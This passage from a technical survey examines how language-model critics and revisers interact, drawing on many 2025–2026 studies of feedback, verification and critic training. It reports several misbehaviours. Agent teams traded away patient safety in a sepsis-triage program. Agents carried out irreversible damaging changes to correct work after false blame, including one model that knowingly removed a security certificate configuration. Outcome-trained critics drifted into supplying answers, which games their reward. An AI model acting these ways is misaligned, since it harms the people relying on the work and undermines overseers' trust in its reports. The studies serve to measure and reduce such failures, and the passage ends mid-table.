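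The two models can also disagree later about whether the work meets a vague criterion. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 web-programming problems, avoids this by giving each criterion a protocol that specifies the starting conditions, the actions to perform, the expected observation and the kind of evidence that counts. Each problem has between 11 and 52 criteria, all fixed before the coding agent starts. Unlike the generator in Anthropic's system, the agent never sees the grading criteria, because the benchmark is meant to test whether it can work from the stated requirements.

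### Evidence that someone else can check

An evidence clause is only useful if someone checks the evidence. Marro and colleagues, who require every critique to carry a witness, define the check as a function

Check(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

where w is the witness, q the question, a the answer and B the verifier's budget, for example its time. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. "Unresolved" gives the verifier the same freedom to abstain that a good contract gives the critic.

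The critic may make three types of claim. An *incorrectness* claim identifies an error, with a counterexample or a failing test as the witness. An *obscurity* claim identifies a gap that prevents anyone from checking the answer within the budget, such as an important step without a justification. An *ill-posedness* claim identifies a problem with the question itself, and its witness might be two incompatible readings of the question. Most contracts have no place for this last type, so a critic that may report only faults in the code cannot report that the request is contradictory.

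Marro and colleagues tested the scheme on mathematics in February 2026. Eight models wrote 352 questions and attempted one another's. A critique counted against an answer only if the verifier confirmed at least one material error, and a complaint about style alone failed. The rules also allowed rejection of critiques that made too many claims, though none did.

Weak models were good enough judges. The ranking of models was almost the same whether humans or any one of the eight models ruled on the claims (rank correlations of at least 0.98), even when the judge was GPT-3.5, which was the worst at answering the questions. In another analysis, with GPT-5.4's judgement as the standard, the models' critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. These results fit the large effect of Opera's audits, in which a model also rules on one narrow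 claim. But they come from a domain where errors usually have short witnesses, and there may be nothing comparable to show for an essay whose only fault is dullness. The experiment also ranked models without revising any answers, so it did not test whether such critiques lead to better repairs.

#### Checking quotations by program

When the output is a text, a program can check part of the evidence. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.5 judge whether papers supported or contradicted reviewers' criticisms of them. To rule that a paper contradicted a criticism, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program then searched the paper for the quotation and downgraded the verdict if it was not there. For example, one reviewer had complained that a paper did not mention an earlier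 study, and the model quoted the sentence that discussed it.

One test of the method used 25 sentences from papers, each turned into a complaint that the paper lacked that content. The model was supposed to refute each complaint for the original paper and uphold it for an unrelated one. It gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 cases.

The search proves that the words are in the paper, but not that they answer the criticism. Complaints that something is missing need another rule, because a critic can't quote text that isn't there. Liu and colleagues required the model to search for at least three different terms before it upheld such a complaint. A coding critic could follow the same rule before it reports that a program lacks input validation.

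As with test runs, the evidence must come from the version being criticized. This experiment used the final papers, but the reviewers had read earlier submissions. Of the criticisms that the model counted as refuted, 89% were complaints that something was missing, and the authors may have added some of it in response. In a revision loop, a complaint about the second draft can likewise look false when checked against the third.

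#### Verified findings in deployed code review

Anthropic's commercial *Code Review* service combines several contract clauses. Separate agents look for different classes of problem in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. A verification step compares each candidate finding with the code's actual behaviour before the service posts it. The service ranks the remaining findings by severity and can report that it found no issues.

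Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the service in March 2026, reports that the service had findings on 31% of the company's own changes under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines. It also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is far below the false-alarm rates of most free-form reviewers, but the rates aren't directly comparable because an engineer may ignore a false finding without marking it. The figure also doesn't cover bugs that the service missed.

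### Dividing access and responsibility

Most contracts are instructions, which a model may fail to follow, but a developer can enforce some clauses by controlling what each model can access. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system with two reviewers. The Corroborator can read the source documents and checks whether they support the draft. The Critic sees only the draft and the assignment, and judges whether the argument is clear and complete. It has no function for opening the sources, so no prompt can make it consult them. The system restricts the Critic because a reviewer that has seen the evidence may not notice when the draft leaves it out.

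A draft has to pass the Corroborator before the Critic scores it, and the writing model revises until the score reaches 85 out of 100. Across 474 projects, the Corroborator checked 733 documents and found at least one unsupported claim in 52% of them. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average.

In one case, the writer had to summarise the themes of a literature review but had only a list of search results as its source. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. A later version that merely listed the papers passed the Corroborator, but the Critic blocked it with a score of 28. The writer then refused to invent a synthesis and proposed four alternatives, and the Critic gave this version 85.

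The figures do not show that separate access caused any improvement. Waites acknowledges not having compared the system with one in which both reviewers saw everything. Waites treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but accepting or rejecting documents by coin toss would produce the same split. The Critic that gave the rising scores also gave the feedback the writer was following. The system also drafted the paper, under human direction.

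*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of reviewers and written criteria. A project manager and eight coding agents, all running the same Claude model, built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

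Review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried assigning a separate reviewer to each coder, having coders review one another, and having the manager review the work. They then repeated all three with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Review may have fallen short partly because each reviewer approved one subtask at a time.

Other changes worked better. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with every coder before the work began. In another, one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The table shows the average change in safety score, in percentage points, relative to the ordinary team. The table also covers a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers.

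| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The specification helped on average, but its effect varied. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 5, but on the recommender it lowered Mythos Preview's score by about 4. The specification and the lead together gave the most reliable results.

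Judging from the transcripts, this was probably because agents in a team ran the complete sepsis program on real data less often, so they less often saw that it was missing patients. When they did see it, they were less likely to act. Appointing a lead changed this behaviour, but the specification did not. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, and so to have guided generators rather than set a standard for critics. A contract for reviewers therefore leaves a gap unless someone is responsible for testing the whole product and free to repair it. All five models were from the Claude family, and on the recommender these behaviours explained much less of the difference.

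### What contracts cost

A contract can exclude a real problem because it doesn't fit any permitted type. In Opera, a critic that notices a second serious bug has to wait until the first note closes, and nothing guarantees that it will raise the bug again. Liu and colleagues measured a similar loss for checklists in peer review. They treated the average score from a large group of unaided reviewers as the target and split the error of a committee of N reviewers into two parts:

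error = variance/N + bias²

The variance comes from reviewers noticing different things, so it shrinks as the committee grows. A larger committee does not reduce the bias, which comes from whatever the checklist leads all reviewers to overlook or overweight. In a simulation with language models as reviewers, a checklist of 100 questions cut a single reviewer's error from 0.82 to 0.21 on papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. But committees without the checklist did as well once they had about ten members, and on papers from ICLR they needed only five.

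These simulated reviewers gave scores but did not guide revisions, so the trade-off probably carries over to critique loops, but the exact numbers won't. A fixed list of issues is most useful when there is only one critic. A developer who can run several critics could leave one unrestricted and send its complaints to a person or an audit instead of directly to the reviser.

Criteria also affect the work in ways their author did not intend. When Anthropic's engineer told the models that "the best designs are museum quality", their web pages began to look alike. The generator had the same criteria as the evaluator, and even its first drafts, made before any critique, were better than those of a model without the criteria. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The designs also became more complex as the generator responded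 to feedback. A developer can look for such effects by comparing outputs across several runs and keeping the earlier versions.

Every clause takes time or compute to enforce. Opera reviews the agent at least every five or ten turns, and each proposal that passes the rules needs another model call. Anthropic's code reviews take about 20 minutes on average. Contracts also need maintenance, because a rule that corrected one model's tendencies may be useless for the next. After an attempt to simplify everything at once failed, Anthropic's engineer removed one component at a time and checked the effect on the result. The same method would show which clauses of a contract are still worth enforcing.

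## What the reviser does with the feedback

A revision can fail even when the critique is accurate, well supported and well timed, because a model still has to turn the comment into a change. Suppose the model revising the median function is told that median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returned 3 instead of 2.5. The table shows several ways the revision can go wrong. In the last row, the function is already correct and the comment is false.

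| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignores the point | The reviser adds a docstring and leaves the calculation alone |
| Complies without fixing the problem | It averages two elements, but takes those at positions 2 and 3, so the call returns 3.5 |
| Fixes the problem but breaks something else | It averages two elements for every list, so [3, 1, 2] gives 1.5 instead of 2 |
| Repeats an earlier draft | After a second version fails, it submits the first one again |
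| Obeys a false alarm | A critic wrongly claims that the answer should be 2, and the reviser makes the function round down |

Obeying a false alarm raises the disruption rate d. The other failures leave a bad output bad, which lowers the recovery rate r.

### Missing the point or breaking something else

Yen and colleagues estimated how often revisions address the feedback. They wrote a labelling prompt based on 14 revisions that had failed to address the feedback, then had Claude Opus 5.5 use it to judge 842 revisions from two coding benchmarks and two benchmarks with rubrics. The revision satisfied none of the requests in the feedback in 186 cases (22%), some of them, at least in part, in 289 (34%), and all of them in 367 (44%). These shares depend on one model's judgement, but they are consistent with the benchmark results, since revisions that satisfied no request almost never passed.

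Some of these failures are easy to detect because the model changed nothing. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its failed program unchanged in 48% of its coding revisions, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. This may partly explain why test details helped Qwen3 Coder Flash so much less than Sonnet.

Other revisions change the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-hustle adviser that had to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined, but in every revision it argued that painting still matters and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

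DeepSeek V4 Pro revised its answer in response to feedback without fixing the problem. Playing a strength coach for women, it correctly refused a request from a member of a men's netball team, but the rubric required the refusal to cite the user's gender explicitly. The model reworded its refusal in every revision, but each time it cited the netball team instead of the user's gender.

Many revisions that satisfied every request still failed, especially on the benchmarks with rubrics, because they broke a requirement that an earlier attempt had met. Even at the 2.1% break rate with a critic that had the rubric, revising an answer that met 20 requirements would break at least one of them about 35% of the time, if breaks were independent.

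Coding agents have the same problem on longer tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of the requirements that agents had already met failed a later check. After 20.9% of successful repairs to a single requirement, the program still failed to meet another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) told agents only that verification had failed. One round of repair fixed a third to a half of their failures but also raised the regression rate by 3 to 9 percentage points. A loop should therefore rerun every check after a revision, including those that passed before.

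### Revising with exact feedback

In most of these experiments, poor feedback could explain some of the failures. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using tasks that a program can check completely. Some tasks required a text of an exact length that kept certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular positions, or a fixed number of sentences with certain words forbidden or the length limited. After each draft, the program reported every violation of the rules that determined success, so the feedback was always correct and complete.

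Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of seven of these models completed.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
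| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The top two rows limit how far the paper's title applies. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only about three of its 1,440 tasks, so exact feedback was almost always enough for the strongest models on these tasks. This may not hold for harder work, since these tasks have no subjective goals and the feedback is always complete. Among the weaker models, size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 8B finished almost 20 points ahead of Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters.

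Jiang and colleagues tested whether some models do badly only because their first drafts are worse, by giving several revisers the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Starting from the other models' drafts, Llama succeeded in 81.2% to 85.4% of cases, while those models succeeded with their own drafts in only 8.3% to 25.4%. Most of the difference therefore comes from how the models revise.

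Jiang and colleagues also measured single revisions, keeping the draft fixed and varying how many words the model had to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for every tested request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much and added too little. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to the requested change in both directions, but it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, where a near miss counts as a failure.

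### Repeating earlier drafts

A draft identical to an earlier one appeared in 84.8% of failed runs on exact length, 78.7% on required words and 90.2% on sentence rules. In roughly 50% to 70% of failed runs, the last three drafts were all the same. On exact-length tasks, runs that had repeated more drafts by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the current draft was from its target. This association does not show that repetition causes failure.

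One possible cause is that the failed attempt stays in the prompt, where the model can copy it. Verma gave a similar explanation for near-identical retries in code repair. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect in small agents. Suppose an agent in context C takes an action a, which fails and produces the observation o. The *corrective gain* is

log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

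where π is the probability that the model writes that action next. A positive value means that the record of the failure makes the agent less likely to repeat the action. A negative value means that the record makes repetition more likely. The paper separates the effect of having the action's text in the context from the effect of marking it as failed, since the two can pull in opposite directions.

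To test the role of history, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had started to repeat, deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, and kept the current draft with its list of violations. On exact-length tasks, this raised the escape rate (how often the next revision broke the repetition) by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. With other models and tasks, the change in escape rate ranged from −60.6 to +36.0 points, and final success usually changed little.

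Shortening the history can also remove useful information. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success changed little on the coding tasks but fell by 6.1 to 14.4 points on three benchmarks with rubrics. A developer could instead clear the history only after a draft repeats, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest this would rescue few runs.

### Wrong answers that survive good advice

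*Feedback Friction* examined persistent errors on questions with known answers, including competition mathematics, science and general knowledge. The solvers were three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. When a solver answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer and any worked solution, then wrote advice. The solver could try again up to ten times.

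The advice helped considerably. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when the feedback gave only the verdict. But every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would reach if it used all the sound advice. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below on GPQA's science questions.

Another model, o4-mini, then read Claude's failed runs. Depending on the benchmark and the version of Claude, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors to a failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to poor feedback. Its labels matched human annotators' labels in 96% of the cases checked. Some of these percentages are based on few errors, because AIME has only 30 problems.

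The paper calls this failure "feedback resistance", a term that covers both models that ignore feedback and models that cannot apply it. One task required multiplication under unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic, and no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. A likely explanation is that the models could not apply the feedback. The failures on multiple-choice questions look more like ignoring the feedback, because models often returned to one or two options that it had already ruled out.

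The paper found no clear link between persistence and the model's initial confidence, its likely familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried raised accuracy, but it still fell short of the target. All the solvers are well behind the late-2026 frontier, so current models may use feedback better.

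### Critiques the reviser cannot carry out

A better critic may add little if the reviser's ability is the limit. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on 1,000 writing tasks by changing only the critic or only the reviser. A judge model rated each critique and how closely the revision followed it, and the benchmark's evaluator scored the text before and after revision. The table shows the average changes, on a ten-point scale, across five comparisons of critics and four of revisers.

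| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger reviser, same critique | – | +1.29 | +0.39 |

Using a larger model as the critic produced higher-rated critiques but hardly improved the revisions. Larger revisers followed the same critique more closely and improved the text more. Part of that improvement may come from ordinary rewriting skill, since a larger model could probably improve a smaller model's text without a critique.

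In one example, Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story. An 8-billion-parameter critic asked for local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the reviser made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue, and the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it. The larger model's critique received a higher rating (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser's rating for following it was much lower (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the mechanism and warn that it does not show that smaller critics are better in general.

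The reviser still needs a critique of the text it is revising. When Qwen3-8B received such critiques from a critic trained for it, its score rose by 2.78 points out of 100. The score rose by 0.97 when the model revised without a critique, and by 0.55 when it received critiques written for other texts. These results favour the contract clause that limits the size of the corrections the critic may request to what the reviser can handle.

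### Acting on false accusations

A reviser that carries out every request will also carry out the mistaken ones. Mao, Qian and colleagues tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* with 14 models on 365 agent tasks. In every scored run, the work was already correct when a message, project file or other source blamed it for a later problem. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the model couldn't access the facts that could settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. To measure harm, the researchers replayed later events, such as connections to a website, and counted how many failed.

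Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate's configuration would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the configuration and asked the certificate provider to check.

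In more than half of the runs where Opus 5 damaged the existing work, it had first cited the evidence supporting that work, so finding the evidence was not enough to protect it. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then made the harmful change.

Acting on a false alarm does less harm when the reviser has to propose a specific fix to a short program. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 17.5% of the edits to supposedly correct programs failed the tests or did not run. Excluding programs that later proved defective, the figure was 28.9% of 121 edits. Together with the study's 5.9% false-alarm rate and 93.1% success rate for fixes to buggy programs, this gives r ≈ 92% and d ≈ 1.7%. Applying every fix automatically would then repair more programs than it broke if more than about 2% of programs were buggy. That threshold is probably too low for real projects,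 because the study used short programs with mostly planted bugs.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong, without saying why, is much more dangerous. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, sending this message after every answer would improve accuracy only if more than about four in five answers were wrong.

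### Readiness to change

A reviser that acts on feedback more readily will repair more failures but also spoil more successes. If the repair rate r and the damage rate d rose by the same factor, the break-even failure rate d/(r + d) would not change. Revision would help more when the failure rate is above break-even and do more harm when it is below. Lowering the break-even rate requires a reviser that can distinguish which comments deserve a change.

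Filtering the feedback can reduce both how often the reviser repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared full arithmetic feedback with a version that cut its volume by 80%. With full feedback, the reviser repaired 5 of 76 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 124 right ones. With the reduced version, it repaired 1 and spoiled none. Final accuracy was almost identical, at 63.0% and 62.5%, though the counts are small.

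Training can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, three models gave up 50% to 74% of their correct answers on average, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. When a reference note supplied evidence against wrong answers, the models corrected 54% to 64% of those answers.

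The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of justified corrections also fell, by 49 to 54 points. Training models both to resist unsupported pressure and to accept justified corrections worked better, though it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviours depend on many of the same internal components, which may be why they are hard to separate.

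However, the ability to use correct feedback and the ability to resist false feedback can be separate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally good at acting on the exact feedback from Jiang and colleagues, but GPT-5.6 Sol damaged correct work more than twice as often when falsely told that it was wrong. The tasks were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Rules outside the model can also make it more selective. Mao and colleagues instructed agents to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or overlooking evidence cut the share to 10.8%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have done no damage. The experiment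 therefore can't show how many justified repairs these rules would prevent.

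## Scoring and training critics by the revisions they produce

To improve a critic, a developer needs a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. Many benchmarks check whether the critic's verdict on the output is right. Others have a person or a model choose the critique they prefer. A developer can also give the critique to a reviser and check whether the revision succeeds. These scores often disagree, so a critic trained to do well on one may do badly on another.

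### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a critic rejects the median function from the first section on the grounds that Python's `sorted` changes the user's original list. The function does have a bug, but this isn't it, since `sorted` returns a new list. A reviser that follows this critique will leave the bug in place.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by having people judge critiques from CRITICBENCH, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues that treats a critique as good if its verdict is right.

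| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Judging critiques by whether their verdicts were correct misclassified 40.6% of them. The verdict was correct in 79% of the good critiques and 86% of the poor ones, so in this sample a correct verdict was not a useful sign of a good critique.

MetaCritique, a scoring method from 2024, instead checks a critique claim by claim. Precision is the share of its claims that are true, and recall is the share of the points in a reference critique that it covers. Suppose a critic says the median function fails on even-length lists, changes the original list, and lacks a docstring. Only the second claim is false, so precision is 2/3. If the reference lists the even-length bug and a crash on an empty list, recall is 1/2. The false claim lowers precision, but the docstring remark raises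 it from 1/2 to 2/3 without helping anyone repair the function. MetaCritique also relies on a language model to write the reference and judge the claims.

### Critiques that people prefer

Preferences between critiques can be just as misleading. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained two critics from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one on a judge model's choices between pairs of critiques and the other on the judge's assessments of the revisions each critique produced. People compared the revision-trained critic with three others on 200 responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

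| Compared with | Critiques | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | +50.5 | +19.5 |

In the first column, the critic trained on preferred critiques came much closer than the untrained models did, but its revisions lost by about as much as theirs. Its critiques were often more thorough, but their suggestions were vaguer.

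On the MATH benchmark, where scoring doesn't depend on anyone's taste, revisions were correct 25.4% of the time with the untrained critic, 21.9% with the critic trained on preferred critiques, and 32.3% with the revision-trained critic. The drop after training on preferred critiques is a reason for caution about systems such as CriticGPT, which learned from human rankings of critiques.

### Scoring the revision

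RealCritic scores critiques by the revisions they produce. A model receives one of 2,093 problems with another model's solution, writes a critique and then writes a revised solution. The score is the share of revised solutions that are correct. About half of the original solutions are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

Across eight sets of problems, GPT-4o averaged 55.1% and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 65.6%. But GPT-4o scored 58.6% when it solved the problems itself. Four of the six models would have done better by ignoring the given solution and starting again, without critiquing it. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this, but the score still depends on both the ability to criticise and the ability to solve.

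A developer can separate them better by giving every critic the same reviser. Even then, one successful revision proves little, because the reviser might have fixed the problem without the critique. The critique's contribution is

P(success with the critique) − P(success of a revision without it)

The second term is the same for all critiques of the same draft, so it does not affect their ranking, and training methods make use of this.

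### Training a critic on outcomes

In outcome-based training, the critic learns by trial and error:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of it.
3. A fixed reviser, which does not learn, revises the draft separately with each critique.
4. A verifier scores each revision, for example 1 if it passes all tests and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the critiques with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

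A common rule for the last step gives critique i the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

where Rᵢ is the score of its revision, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If 4 of 16 critiques lead to success, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The four successful critiques get a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the group teaches the critic nothing.

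Training a critic by the revisions it produces doesn't require anyone to write reference critiques or label the errors in the draft. The verifier is used only in training, so the critic, like the one in WebLoop, needs no test results when it is in use.

#### Programming

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 32-billion-parameter critic called CTRL in two stages. In the first stage, the untrained model wrote critiques after seeing each program's test results, and the critic learned to imitate those critiques without seeing the results. In the second stage, the critic learned from outcomes through the procedure above.

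The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems on which 7.9% of first drafts passed. The verdict score balances accuracy on passing and failing programs. The recovery and disruption rates follow from the published counts.

| Critic | Verdict score | Passing after revision | Recovery rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23.1% |
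| After imitation | 68.6 | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38.5% |
| After outcome training | 69.1 | 11.8% | 5.1% | 10.8% |

Training the critic by imitation produced nearly all of the improvement in its verdicts. It did not raise the final pass rate, because the critic led the reviser to break more of the working programs. Outcome training made the critiques useful, though it hardly changed the verdicts. The estimates of how often revision broke working programs are uncertain because so few first drafts passed.

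An untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.8%. At least on this benchmark, then, an outcome-trained critic without test results was about as useful as an untrained critic with them. Showing the reviser the raw test output without a critique gave only 9.0%.

The trained critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger generator, on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

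The reward also affected how the critic asked for changes. Revisions made after CTRL's critiques kept less of the original code than those made after self-critique. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of first drafts. A reward for passing tests does not discourage large rewrites, so a developer who wants small corrections has to add that requirement.

#### Tasks without tests

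Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to dialogue and summaries by using a judge model in place of the tests. For each critique, the reviser writes five new versions. The judge compares each one with the draft in both orders and gives 1 if it prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. The average of these ten scores is the critique's *utility*, U(c). The critic's probability of writing a critique then moves from p(c) towards

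p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(U(c)/β)

so useful critiques become more likely, and a smaller β makes the change stronger.

The critic can learn the judge's biases this way. In human comparisons, its revisions led those of the critic trained on preferred critiques by 52.5 points on code and 37.5 on mathematics, but trailed by 7.5 on dialogue. These results suggest that its advantage was greatest on tasks where answers can be right or wrong, though each figure rests on only 40 responses. The least accurate judge tested produced the worst critic, but most of the others, including the critic's own model, gave results similar to one another.

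#### Agents in the middle of a task

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) extended outcome training to agents that are still working. Its method, Caddie, pauses an agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues from that point to the end of the task once with each piece, and the critic is rewarded according to whether the agent succeeds. This compares the advice fairly, but it requires 16 continuations for every pause and a way to restore the environment each time, which is difficult when the agent has changed files or used outside services.

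The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts. In one version, the agent searches 20 supplied passages and can ask the critic for advice up to three times. The critic has only 4 billion parameters and was trained with Qwen3-4B as the agent. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Caddie |
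|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The paper's headline result is the 25.31-point gain for Qwen3-4B. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead, a critic trained for that setting raised Qwen3-4B's score by 10.75 points and the other models' scores by between 0.8 and 6.2. Some of the gain may come from advice on how to phrase the answer, because answers had to match a reference almost word for word.

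Kimi K3 is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter critic, but without training as a critic, it gave worse critiques, and its advice lowered the scores of the two strongest agents. The timing of the critique also mattered. In a separate test with a single critique, giving it at step 4 instead of step 3 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 17.8% to 30.9%.

#### When the critic solves the task

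Outcome training rewards a critic for any feedback that makes the revision succeed, and the most reliable feedback is often the answer itself. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on mathematics problems that need no outside information, the critic began to write solutions for the agent to follow after a few hundred training steps, and it did so increasingly as training continued.

Rewarding a critic for correct revisions favors giving the solution over giving a hint. If a hint leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6, while a correct solution that the agent always copies earns 1, the maximum. Training therefore turns the critic into a second solver, whose advice is only as good as its own answers.

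Tasks that require searches or other actions make it harder for the critic to supply the answer itself, because it often lacks the information, but they don't rule it out. The MuSiQue critic's instructions told it not to answer the question, but in some of the published examples from other tasks, the critic gave the agent the exact title to submit or the exact command and item number to use. The agent had already found the necessary information in those cases, so the advice was useful, but it was closer to doing the last step for the agent than to criticising its work.

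### Filtering critiques by their results

A simpler approach is to generate many critiques, keep those that lead to good revisions, and train on them. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chinese grammar correction. A model that could see the reference correction wrote a critique of each attempted correction. The researchers kept the critique only if a reviser that followed it produced the reference sentence exactly. They then trained the critic on the resulting 253,223 examples to write critiques without seeing the reference.

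The next experiment tested four conditions with Qwen3-8B as the generator and reviser. Precision is the share of the model's edits that are correct, recall is the share of necessary edits it makes, and F0.5 combines them with more weight on precision.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
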